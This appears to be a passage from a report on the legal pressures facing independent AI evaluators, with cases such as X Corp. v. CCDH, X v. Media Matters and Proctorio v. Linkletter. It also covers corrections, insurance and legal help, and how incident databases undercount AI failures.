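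The correction should go at the top of the page, with a date, the original statement and the reason for the change. A short note is enough: "We first reported nine wrong deadlines out of 20. The correct number is seven, because we missed a rule change in one county." The evaluator should also correct its social media posts and write to any outlet that repeated the old figure. Some security products kept blocking MeetingTV after Koi Security's correction.

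None of Ostrane's complaints requires a retest. Retesting makes more sense when the first test was invalid, for example because a script cut off the end of every answer. The evaluator should then withdraw the affected scores until it has new ones.

### How a correction affects liability

A correction can limit the damage from a false statement, and therefore the compensation, though it doesn't erase the statement. Some US states have laws that reward corrections. In California, someone who sues a daily or weekly news publication can usually recover only proven financial losses, unless they asked for a correction within 20 days of learning of the statement and the publication failed to print a proper one within three weeks. This protection might not cover a nonprofit that publishes two reports a year.

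English law lets a publisher make a formal offer to correct a disputed statement, apologize and pay compensation. If the vendor accepts, the case ends, and if a judge sets the compensation, it is usually lower than it would otherwise be. If the vendor refuses, the offer can be a defense unless the publisher knew the statement was false or didn't care whether it was true.

In the United States, actual malice depends on what the publisher knew when it published, so a mistake discovered later doesn't prove it. Evaluators sometimes worry that a correction will look like a confession, but tweeting the old headline after Ostrane's letter arrives is much more dangerous, because the evaluator can no longer say it didn't know about the mistake.

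### When a settlement demands a retraction

A vendor that settles often wants a public statement as well as an end to the case. NSS Labs retracted its CrowdStrike results when it settled, but Consumers Union settled with Suzuki without retracting anything.

A joint statement is one alternative to a full retraction. Erik Johnson, a student, sued the exam-monitoring company Proctorio after it used copyright complaints to have his critical tweets removed, and they later settled. Proctorio's *Legal Update* says of their dispute, "We both understand that a more nuanced discussion is required." It also says the company and its algorithm are not racist "just because" the product uses some camera-based technology. The statement gives readers Proctorio's position without Johnson having to call his whole criticism false.

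An evaluator should retract a finding only if it no longer believes the finding. If it can't afford to continue the dispute and the vendor insists on a retraction, it can at least try to keep the test data public and refuse any promise not to test the vendor's products again. An insurer may prefer to settle because a retraction costs it nothing, so the evaluator should check beforehand who has the final say over a settlement.

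### X Corp. v. Center for Countering Digital Hate

A company can sue over a report without claiming that anything in it is false. X Corp., which runs the social network formerly called Twitter, filed such a suit in July 2023 against the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), the group that later tested chatbots on violence.

CCDH had published a report that February, "Toxic Twitter", which estimated that ten accounts Twitter had banned and then reinstated could bring in up to $19 million a year in advertising. To study the accounts, CCDH collected 9,615 public tweets with a scraping tool, which automatically copies data from a website. For other work, it allegedly used a login belonging to the European Climate Foundation to access data held by Brandwatch, a company that analyzes social media.

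X said at least eight advertisers immediately paused spending after seeing CCDH's publications, and it demanded "at least tens of millions of dollars." Judge Charles Breyer dismissed the suit in March 2024. The table follows his reasoning in *Order Granting CCDH Motion to Dismiss and Strike* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2024).

| Claim | What X said CCDH did | Why it failed |
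|---|---|---|
| Breach of contract | Scraped tweets, which X's terms forbade | X's losses came from what CCDH published, and CCDH couldn't have foreseen them when it joined Twitter in 2019 |
| Computer Fraud and Abuse Act | Used a borrowed login to reach X's data | X described no technical harm. The data was intact, and the servers were Brandwatch's |
| Interference with a contract, and inducing a breach | Made Brandwatch break its promise to keep the data secure | CCDH hadn't persuaded Brandwatch to do anything, and X again wanted compensation for the effects of speech |

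At the hearing, X conceded that it would have suffered none of the losses it claimed if CCDH had scraped the tweets but published nothing. Breyer concluded that X wanted "to be spared the burdens of pleading a defamation claim" while collecting money for harm to its reputation, which the First Amendment doesn't allow.

X has appealed and calls its suit a "vanilla breach of contract" case about economic losses, according to MLex's *X Corp. moves to revive data-scraping case* (2024). MediaPost's *X Petitions To Revive Claims Against Hate Speech Researchers* reports that X considers CCDH an activist group that took and manipulated data to hurt its business, not a news organization. The Ninth Circuit heard the appeal on 30 September 2026 and hasn't ruled, according to the Knight Institute's *X Corp. v. Center for Countering Digital Hate*. Law360's *9th Circ. Judges Doubt X's Claims Against Anti-Hate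 Group* reported that the judges seemed skeptical of X's case. One questioned its claim for contract damages, and another doubted that the nonprofits could be liable for publishing true information.

### What the ruling means for AI testers

If the ruling survives, it should help an evaluator who breaks a vendor's ban on automated queries and then publishes an accurate report. The vendor could sue over the queries, but it would struggle to recover damages for customers it lost because of the report.

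An AI vendor could still claim losses caused directly by the testing. Breyer discussed an earlier case in which Planned Parenthood recovered the cost of extra security after activists secretly recorded its staff. It would probably have needed that security even if nobody had published the recordings. A vendor might similarly claim the computing cost of 500,000 scripted questions, or the cost of engineers' time if the testing disrupted the service.

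X made a similar argument late in the case. It said its staff had spent perhaps more than 100 hours investigating, and that new defenses against scraping had cost tens of thousands of dollars or more. Breyer didn't find this plausible for fewer than 10,000 public tweets, especially since CCDH had described its method in the report. That description had also given X its best evidence of a breach. An evaluator is still better off publishing its method, because readers need it and the vendor can probably find scripted queries in its own logs.

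The ruling is less useful against a no-publication clause. CCDH's alleged breach was collecting the tweets, whereas someone who publishes a benchmark of Luma AI's video generator breaks the contract by publishing it. In 1991 the Supreme Court allowed a claim of that kind by a source who lost his job after newspapers promised him confidentiality and then named him. A vendor could cite that case, but the source hadn't sought damages for harm to his reputation, and the Consumer Review Fairness Act may void the clause anyway.

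Foreseeability could also be harder for an AI evaluator to dispute. CCDH opened its account four years before its report, when Twitter had different owners and different hate speech rules. An evaluator who opens a chatbot account to test the product for a report due that week can hardly say that it never considered publication.

Breyer didn't decide whether using the borrowed Brandwatch login was unauthorized access, so an evaluator shouldn't assume it can safely borrow a company's enterprise account to test a product.

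### X Corp. v. Media Matters

X's other major suit has gone much worse for the critic. In November 2023 Media Matters, a left-leaning nonprofit that monitors the media, published an article showing advertisements on X beside extremist posts. One was an Oracle advertisement next to an image of Adolf Hitler, according to a later court filing by Media Matters (2024). X's owner, Elon Musk, promised a "thermonuclear" lawsuit, and X sued in Texas two days later.

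In its complaint, X Corp. (2023) called the coverage "a blatant smear campaign" and said Media Matters had falsely portrayed the platform as unsafe for advertisers. It accused Media Matters of engineering the results by following only extremist accounts and big brands, then refreshing the page until the two appeared together. X sued for business disparagement, which is much the same as product disparagement, and for interference with its advertising contracts and prospects.

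This dispute is closer to AI testing than the scraping case is. The screenshots could all be genuine and still mislead readers about how often such pairings occurred. An evaluator that kept rewording a prompt until the chatbot failed, and didn't say so, would face the same accusation.

A Texas judge refused to dismiss the suit in 2024. Techdirt's *Elon Musk’s Ridiculous SLAPP Suit Gets Green Light from Partisan Judge* (2024) argued that with this decision Musk had effectively won, whatever the eventual result. The article is openly hostile, but the following two years support its point about cost. The parties have fought over where to hold the case, and in July 2025 an appeals court told the Texas judge to reconsider whether to move it to California (Bloomberg Law, *X Corp. Will Again Face Media Matters’ Texas to California Bid*, 2025). The case was still in Texas in April 2026, when the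 judge ordered Media Matters to give X employee lists and information about its editorial process (Brewer, *Judge Orders Media Matters To Give X Its Employee Lists*, 2026).

X had earlier obtained an order for the name and address of every Media Matters donor, according to the Knight Institute. The Fifth Circuit put that order on hold in October 2024. Even a temporary order could frighten donors, because an organization can't promise them anonymity while judges are still deciding whether it must identify them.

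X's companies also sued Media Matters in Ireland and Singapore. Michigan Public's *Media Matters sues Elon Musk's X over 'libel tourism' legal assault* (2025) reports that Media Matters responded in March 2025 by suing in California over what it called "libel tourism." It won an order blocking the foreign cases, but in December the Ninth Circuit overturned the order because Media Matters had waited too long to request it. Bloomberg Law's *X Can Proceed With International Lawsuits Against Media Matters* (2025) adds that Media Matters says it has spent millions of dollars on the dispute. An evaluator sued abroad should find out at once whether it can challenge the choice of country.

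### Proctorio v. Linkletter

Proctorio's software uses webcams and automated analysis to monitor students during online exams. In 2020 Ian Linkletter, who worked at the University of British Columbia, criticized it on Twitter and linked to the company's instructional videos on YouTube. The videos were "unlisted," so anyone with the link could watch them but they didn't appear in searches.

Proctorio sued the librarian personally for breach of confidence and copyright infringement, not defamation. According to Slashdot's *Proctorio Settles Curious Lawsuit With Librarian Who Shared Public YouTube Videos*, which quotes Ars Technica, he had also posted screenshots of the company's help center and of course material describing how the software worked. Proctorio told the court that the YouTube videos were private and contained confidential information. Ars Technica considered that claim spurious,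 because anyone with the links could watch them. Proctorio quickly won a temporary injunction.

British Columbia has an anti-SLAPP law, but its courts refused to use it to end the case. The parties settled after five years.

Linkletter's supporters thought Proctorio was punishing a critic, while Proctorio said it was protecting confidential material. The case would have been harder to bring if he had described the videos in his own words. An AI evaluator can likewise reduce the risk by publishing the chatbot's answers, describing the vendor's help pages in its own words, and copying only the sentences needed to prove a point. Readers then have less of the original text to check, so the evaluator should keep full copies of the pages in case anyone disputes its account.

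### Pressure outside a defamation suit

A vendor may respond to a report by closing the evaluator's account, so the evaluator should download its records before publishing. If the vendor does close the account, the evaluator should ask which specific rule it broke and request a human review. If the vendor refuses to reopen the account, the evaluator can report the date and the stated reason. It shouldn't call the closure retaliation without evidence, since an automatic filter may have flagged the test prompts.

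Critics can also receive subpoenas, which are legal demands for documents or testimony, in lawsuits they aren't a party to. In 2025, while Elon Musk was suing OpenAI, the company subpoenaed several nonprofits that had criticized it, including Encode and The Midas Project. OpenAI said it wanted to know whether Musk was funding or coordinating with its critics. The groups denied that Musk was behind them. The requests were broad, with some covering the groups' work on AI legislation, and the groups saw them as intimidation. Someone who gets a subpoena can ask a court to narrow it, but has to pay a lawyer.

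Government investigations can be harder to escape. Texas's attorney general, Ken Paxton, began investigating Media Matters in November 2023, saying it might have manipulated data about X. Media Matters sued, calling the investigation retaliation for its journalism. A federal judge blocked Paxton's demand for documents, and an appeals court upheld that decision in May 2025.

The same month, the Federal Trade Commission demanded documents from Media Matters, saying it was investigating whether groups had illegally coordinated advertising boycotts. In August 2025 Judge Sparkle Sooknanan temporarily blocked the demand, finding that "retaliatory animus" had motivated it, according to Techdirt's *Federal Judge Delivers Judicial Smackdown To FTC’s Politically Motivated Attack* (2025). In 2026 civil-liberties groups filed a brief supporting Media Matters, according to the ACLU of D.C.'s *Media Matters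 for America v. Federal Trade Commission* (2026).

Boycotts can raise antitrust questions when competitors agree on them. An evaluator that only publishes scores faces little antitrust risk, but the risk increases if it also organizes the vendor's customers to leave together.

### Paying for a defense

Winning a lawsuit early is still expensive. After Breyer dismissed X's suit, CCDH asked for $300,000 in legal fees, and the two sides settled that request in May 2024, according to Law360's *X Corp v. Center for Countering Digital Hate, Inc., et al*. The appeal has since added more than two years of work. Many small evaluators couldn't pay $300,000 up front and wait to recover part of it.

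Media liability insurance can cover defamation claims and the cost of defending them. Suppose a policy pays up to $250,000, including legal fees, after the evaluator pays the first $25,000. If the defense costs $300,000, the evaluator pays $50,000 in total, and the policy has nothing left for damages or a settlement. Evaluators should ask whether legal fees count toward the limit before buying a policy. They should also ask whether it covers contract claims, computer-access claims, subpoenas and foreign lawsuits, since a policy written for newspapers may exclude some of them.

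Insurance is best bought before testing begins. Tyler Johnston, who runs The Midas Project, said insurers declined to cover the group after OpenAI's subpoena.

University researchers may have free legal help, but the university's lawyers work for the university. They could advise it to settle or distance itself from a study when the researcher wants to fight. Companies also sue researchers personally, as a Johnson & Johnson subsidiary did over studies of talc. A judge dismissed those researchers from the suit, according to Law360's *Defamation Litigation Roundup*. Before publishing, a researcher should ask the university to confirm in writing that it will pay for her own defense, and ask whether that covers work done on a personal account.

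Several outside groups offer legal help. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press runs a legal hotline for journalists. The Electronic Frontier Foundation represented Erik Johnson against Proctorio, and it joined the Knight Institute and the ACLU in supporting CCDH with briefs. The briefs may have helped CCDH's arguments, but CCDH still needed its own lawyers. The Security Research Legal Defense Fund helps pay the legal fees of people who find and report security flaws in good faith, so someone who measured a chatbot's wrong answers might not qualify.

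These groups choose their cases, so a small evaluator can't count on their help. It can ask one of them, or a media lawyer, to read the report before publication. A few hours of a lawyer's time cost far less than a lawsuit, and the lawyer will already know the evidence if the vendor sends a legal threat.

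## Which failures reach the public

X's lawsuit against the Center for Countering Digital Hate is easy to study because the report, the complaint and the ruling are all public, but there is almost no record of researchers who read a vendor's terms of service and quietly choose a safer project.

Researchers have described giving up projects for fear of legal trouble, but nobody knows how many AI failures stay hidden for that reason. Public records of AI failures lean heavily toward famous companies, but they would probably do so even if no vendor had ever threatened anyone, because famous products have more users and many are easier to test.

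### What researchers say about legal fear

The best-known figure comes from a 2016 survey of 414 security researchers by a working group that the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Commerce Department, had convened. Sixty percent said the threat of legal action was a reason they might not work with a vendor to disclose a flaw. FedScoop reported that 210 of the 414 researchers were American and that about half worked independently.

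A researcher who avoids the vendor can still publish, perhaps anonymously, and 92 percent said they generally used some form of coordinated disclosure. The 60 percent figure is therefore not the share of researchers silenced by fear. According to Threatpost's *Bug Hunters Prefer Communication Over Compensation*, the working group wrote that fear of legal action was "not a barrier per se" but could change how researchers disclosed flaws.

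More recently, Doe and Whittaker (2026) surveyed 90 security researchers and 22 journalists for *Under Pressure* between December 2025 and January 2026. About half had received a legal threat, and 63 percent of those said they hadn't retracted or changed their work. But 44 percent of all respondents, including some who had received no threats, said fear of threats had affected their research or reporting. That question also covered threats from criminals, so legal threats from vendors can't account for all of the 44 percent.

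Doe and Whittaker recruited survey respondents through their own websites and social media. People with a story about a threat were probably more likely to answer, which would make threats look more common than they are. Threats would also look less effective than they are, because people who had left the field over one were probably less likely to see the survey.

The most detailed account is *Sticking their heads out above the parapets* (Park and Thomas, 2026), based on interviews with 36 researchers in Britain and the United States about 130 projects and incidents, and with eight professionals who help researchers in legal trouble. *The Legal Risks That Chill Good-Faith Security Research* (Pisaniello, Park and Thomas, 2026), a summary of the findings, reports that some researchers abandoned projects, withheld findings or avoided whole subjects. Contract law was by far the most common legal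 worry, ahead of computer-access law, copyright law and defamation.

*Above the Parapets*, a post by Disclose.io, quotes one researcher as saying, "I just bowed and pulled the talk, simple as that." Others found security flaws and told nobody. Three of them described offers of "life-changing money" for the flaws and their silence.

These interviews are good evidence that legal risk keeps some findings from the public, but they can't show how often. Park and Thomas looked for people who had experienced legal risk, so the interviews provide little evidence about researchers who hadn't.

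Nobody appears to have published a comparable survey of AI evaluators. The closest substitute is what Longpre and colleagues observed in informal discussions with people in the field in 2024. Some researchers waited for others to go first, some showed their findings only to close contacts, and some chose milder tests, such as prompting a model for offensive text instead of offensive images. If many evaluators act in these ways, the missing reports are more serious on average than the published ones.

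### Lists of legal threats

Disclose.io also keeps a public list called *Research Threats*, which had 75 confirmed incidents in July 2026. Each entry gives the date, the people involved, the subject of the research and what happened next. One describes the Polish train maker Newag, which sued researchers who said they had found software locks that disabled its trains after competitors repaired them. Newag's claims included copyright infringement and defamation.

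The list is useful for checking whether a company has threatened researchers before, but it undercounts threats. It has no entries between July 2024 and May 2026, although Eurostar's dispute with the testers of its chatbot happened in that period. X's suits against the Center for Countering Digital Hate and Media Matters are also missing, presumably because the list covers only people who report security flaws.

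Private threats are a bigger gap. Disclose.io says in *disclose.io/threats* that it includes only cases that became public in some form. A settlement or non-disclosure agreement can stop a researcher from talking, and a researcher who receives a threat may drop the report without telling anyone. The threats that work best are therefore the least likely to appear on the list.

Disclose.io tells researchers that a company's absence from the list is informative. With this many gaps, it isn't very informative.

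### How failures get into incident databases

Several public databases collect AI failures, including the AI Incident Database and a monitor run by the OECD. Both rely mainly on news reports. Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025), in *From Incidents to Insights*, warn that the AI Incident Database is not a representative sample. People submit only a very small fraction of the incidents that the media report, and nearly all the articles they submit are in English. Often a single prolific submitter supplies many of the articles about an incident, so the number of articles is a poor measure of public interest.

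*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) sets out the steps between a failure and a database entry. Somebody has to notice the harm, recognize that AI caused it, keep a record and get that record to someone who will report it. The report then has to be picked up for the database and judged to fit. If each of these six steps lost half of the remaining failures, only one in 64 would get in.

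Mengesha and colleagues think a shocking chatbot answer that spreads on social media is very likely to be recorded, while a credit-scoring model that penalizes certain postcodes in a non-English-speaking country is unlikely to be, because the victims may not have the money to sue and journalists may not notice. Their judgment is reasonable, but they haven't measured the odds in either case.

*Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) combined three incident databases into 9,001 incidents and matched 1,901 of them to companies that file reports with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Alphabet, Meta, Tesla, Amazon and Microsoft accounted for 76 percent of the matched incidents. That figure excludes private companies such as OpenAI, which had more incidents than any listed company except Alphabet.

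The AI Incident Database also covers some products sold to police. Its entry on ShotSpotter, the gunshot-detection company that sued VICE, includes Techdirt's *Judge Tosses Defamation Suit Brought By ShotSpotter Against Vice Media* (2022), so the company's lawsuit added to the public record about its product.

ShotSpotter's engineer testified at criminal trials, but a hospital that stops using an AI tool after several missed diagnoses may never have to publicly explain why. Its doctors may not know that the tool was at fault, and privacy law may stop them from giving patients' records to a journalist.

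*A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) points out that employees may also hide failures because they weren't supposed to be using AI. Slow harms are hard to record too. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), an analysis of 1,331 incidents involving children, notes that growing dependence on a chatbot rarely produces a single event to report.

Vendors do little to fill these gaps. Allmendinger and colleagues found that companies reported in their filings fewer than 2 percent of the matched incidents. Those filings are for investors, and one bad chatbot answer rarely matters to the finances of a company the size of Alphabet.

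### Why the counts can mislead

Mengesha and colleagues point out that the number of recorded incidents mixes up how much people use a product, how often it causes harm and how likely anyone is to report the harm. As a simple formula:

recorded failures = uses × failures per use × share of failures recorded

Suppose people use a consumer chatbot 100 million times and it fails seriously once in every million uses. If 5 percent of those 100 failures reach a database, it will contain five. A hospital tool has only one million uses but fails 50 times as often. If 2 percent of its 50 failures reach the database, the database will contain one of them. The chatbot then looks five times worse than the hospital tool, although its failure rate per use is one-fiftieth as high.

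Even the number of entries can be a poor guide to the number of failures. Mengesha and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database for American conversations in which a chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found two entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025. But they estimated that the 12 entries represented between 10,014 and 110,025 conversations, apparently because a few summarized the experience of many users. Three of the 12 were reports of safety tests, so what evaluators choose to test also affects the database.

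Counts of reported failures also depend on how much attention AI gets. According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), public attention to AI leads to more reports, but journalists may lose interest in individual failures as the technology becomes routine. A falling count could therefore mean safer products or less press coverage.

### Legal pressure, money and popularity

Vendors' own publications are the most direct evidence of commercial pressure. Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, scored how much detail developers and outsiders gave on subjects such as bias, privacy and environmental cost. Developers' reports at release averaged 0.77 out of 3, compared with 2.64 for outside evaluations. One person at a for-profit developer told the researchers that, in the current political climate, bias was "something we downplay." Another said companies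 left out environmental figures because they "don't want to make themselves look bad."

Reuel and colleagues interviewed only ten people, but these statements are fairly convincing because the interviewees had little to gain by making them. Outsiders can test a model for bias themselves, but they can't do much about missing figures on electricity use or content moderators' pay, because only the vendor and its suppliers have them.

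Money also affects which outsiders can do the work. *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (Harrington and Vermeulen, 2024), a report supported by the Mozilla Foundation, found that robust testing can be expensive. Some vendors offered researchers cheaper access, but the vendors chose who got it and could favor work that was less commercially threatening. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* examined 519 evaluations cited in 75 system cards, which are documents developers publish about their models. Developers had done 68 percent of the evaluations internally, and some of the outside evaluators received money from developers they helped evaluate.

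The table shows how strong the evidence is for each likely influence on which failures become public.

| Influence | How it could work | Evidence | Another explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap public access | Anyone can test a consumer chatbot, but a hospital's tool may require the hospital's permission | Good evidence that cost and access limit research; no estimate of the failures this hides | Evaluators choose products that many people use |
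| No-publication clauses | The evaluator never starts, or never publishes | Researchers name contract law as their main legal worry; nobody has counted the AI reports it stopped | Specialist business software might get few outside tests anyway |
| Vendor size | Journalists ignore small vendors, while large ones can afford long lawsuits | A few large companies dominate the records; no good evidence on how many reports their lawyers prevent | Large vendors have more users and so more failures |
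| The evaluator's funds | A poor evaluator can't afford a large test or a legal defense | Some threatened researchers retracted because they had no backing | A well-funded evaluator may simply have other interests |
| Failures that fit in a screenshot | One shocking answer is easy to understand and share | Researchers who study the databases agree that sudden, dramatic events are overrepresented, but haven't measured by how much | Slow harms are harder to trace to AI, even for experts |

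Popularity is the strongest alternative to legal pressure as an explanation for which failures reach the public. Reuel and colleagues found that outside evaluators concentrated on American models, followed by Chinese ones, and thought this was mainly because those models were popular. They couldn't check this properly, because vendors rarely publish usage figures, and the study's search favored well-known models. Still, it makes sense for an evaluator with a small budget to test what most people use.

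Some findings may also go unreported because researchers don't know where to send them, which better legal protection alone wouldn't fix. The Knight First Amendment Institute says there is no shared system for distributing reports of AI flaws, so some researchers tell one developer but not others whose products may have the same flaw.

If large vendors' lawyers were the main influence on which failures reach the public, those vendors should have fewer published failures per user than small vendors with similar products. Testing this would require usage figures that the vendors mostly keep private.

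### Too few reports, or too many bad ones

People who worry about suppression can cite the researchers who dropped projects or withheld flaws they had found. Vendors worry instead that a weak test will damage a good product, and they can cite Stiftung Warentest's withdrawn smoke-detector rating and Koi Security's mistaken report on MeetingTV.

Both problems can exist at once, so the public may hear too much about one company's product and too little about another's. Suppose 5 percent of tests wrongly find a serious failure. A chatbot tested 100 times a year will get about five false alarms, and journalists are more likely to report those than the tests it passed. A hospital product tested twice a year will get about one false alarm in ten years, but its real failures may also go unnoticed.

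The risk of a lawsuit probably makes evaluators more careful, and checking a report before publication is worth the trouble. But legal threats don't reliably separate bad reports from good ones. In Doe and Whittaker's survey, some people retracted because an employer didn't want to risk a lawsuit, or because they had no lawyer or employer to support them, and none of these reasons depends on whether the finding was true. Careful students may therefore give up, and careless evaluators may still publish if they have good insurance.

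### How to measure the effect

A randomized trial could show how much fear of legal action reduces publication. Researchers would recruit evaluators who had found a failure in a named product but hadn't yet decided whether to publish. They would offer half of them, chosen at random, a lawyer's review and a guarantee to pay for any legal defense, and offer the other half the same help six months later. The main result would be the share of each group that had published a report naming the product by the end of those six months.

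If 60 percent published without help and 75 percent with it, the trial would need about 150 evaluators in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. Finding 300 evaluators with unpublished failures would be difficult, and some would be afraid to disclose them even to the trial's organizers.

Experts who didn't know which evaluators had received help would also judge how accurate and serious each finding was. If the extra reports were mostly accurate and serious, fear of legal action had been keeping evaluators from publishing things the public should know. If they were mostly weak, vendors would have a better case that this fear did some good.

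The trial would miss failures that nobody had looked for, such as those in hospitals. Epidemiologists often estimate how many cases of a disease went unrecorded by comparing two incomplete lists, and the same method could work here. Suppose a group of hospitals opened its internal error logs and researchers found 50 serious AI failures in them. Suppose also that incident databases contained 20 failures from the same hospitals and period, five of which were also in the logs.

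The logs therefore recorded a quarter of the failures in the databases. If they recorded a quarter of all failures, the total would be 200, and the databases would contain one in ten. The true total would probably be higher, because dramatic failures are more likely than others to appear in both the logs and the databases.

Researchers could then compare hospitals whose contracts forbid publishing performance data with hospitals whose contracts allow it. If the databases contained one in 20 of the first group's failures and one in seven of the second group's, the bans would be a likely reason for the difference, provided the hospitals used similar products and kept equally good logs.
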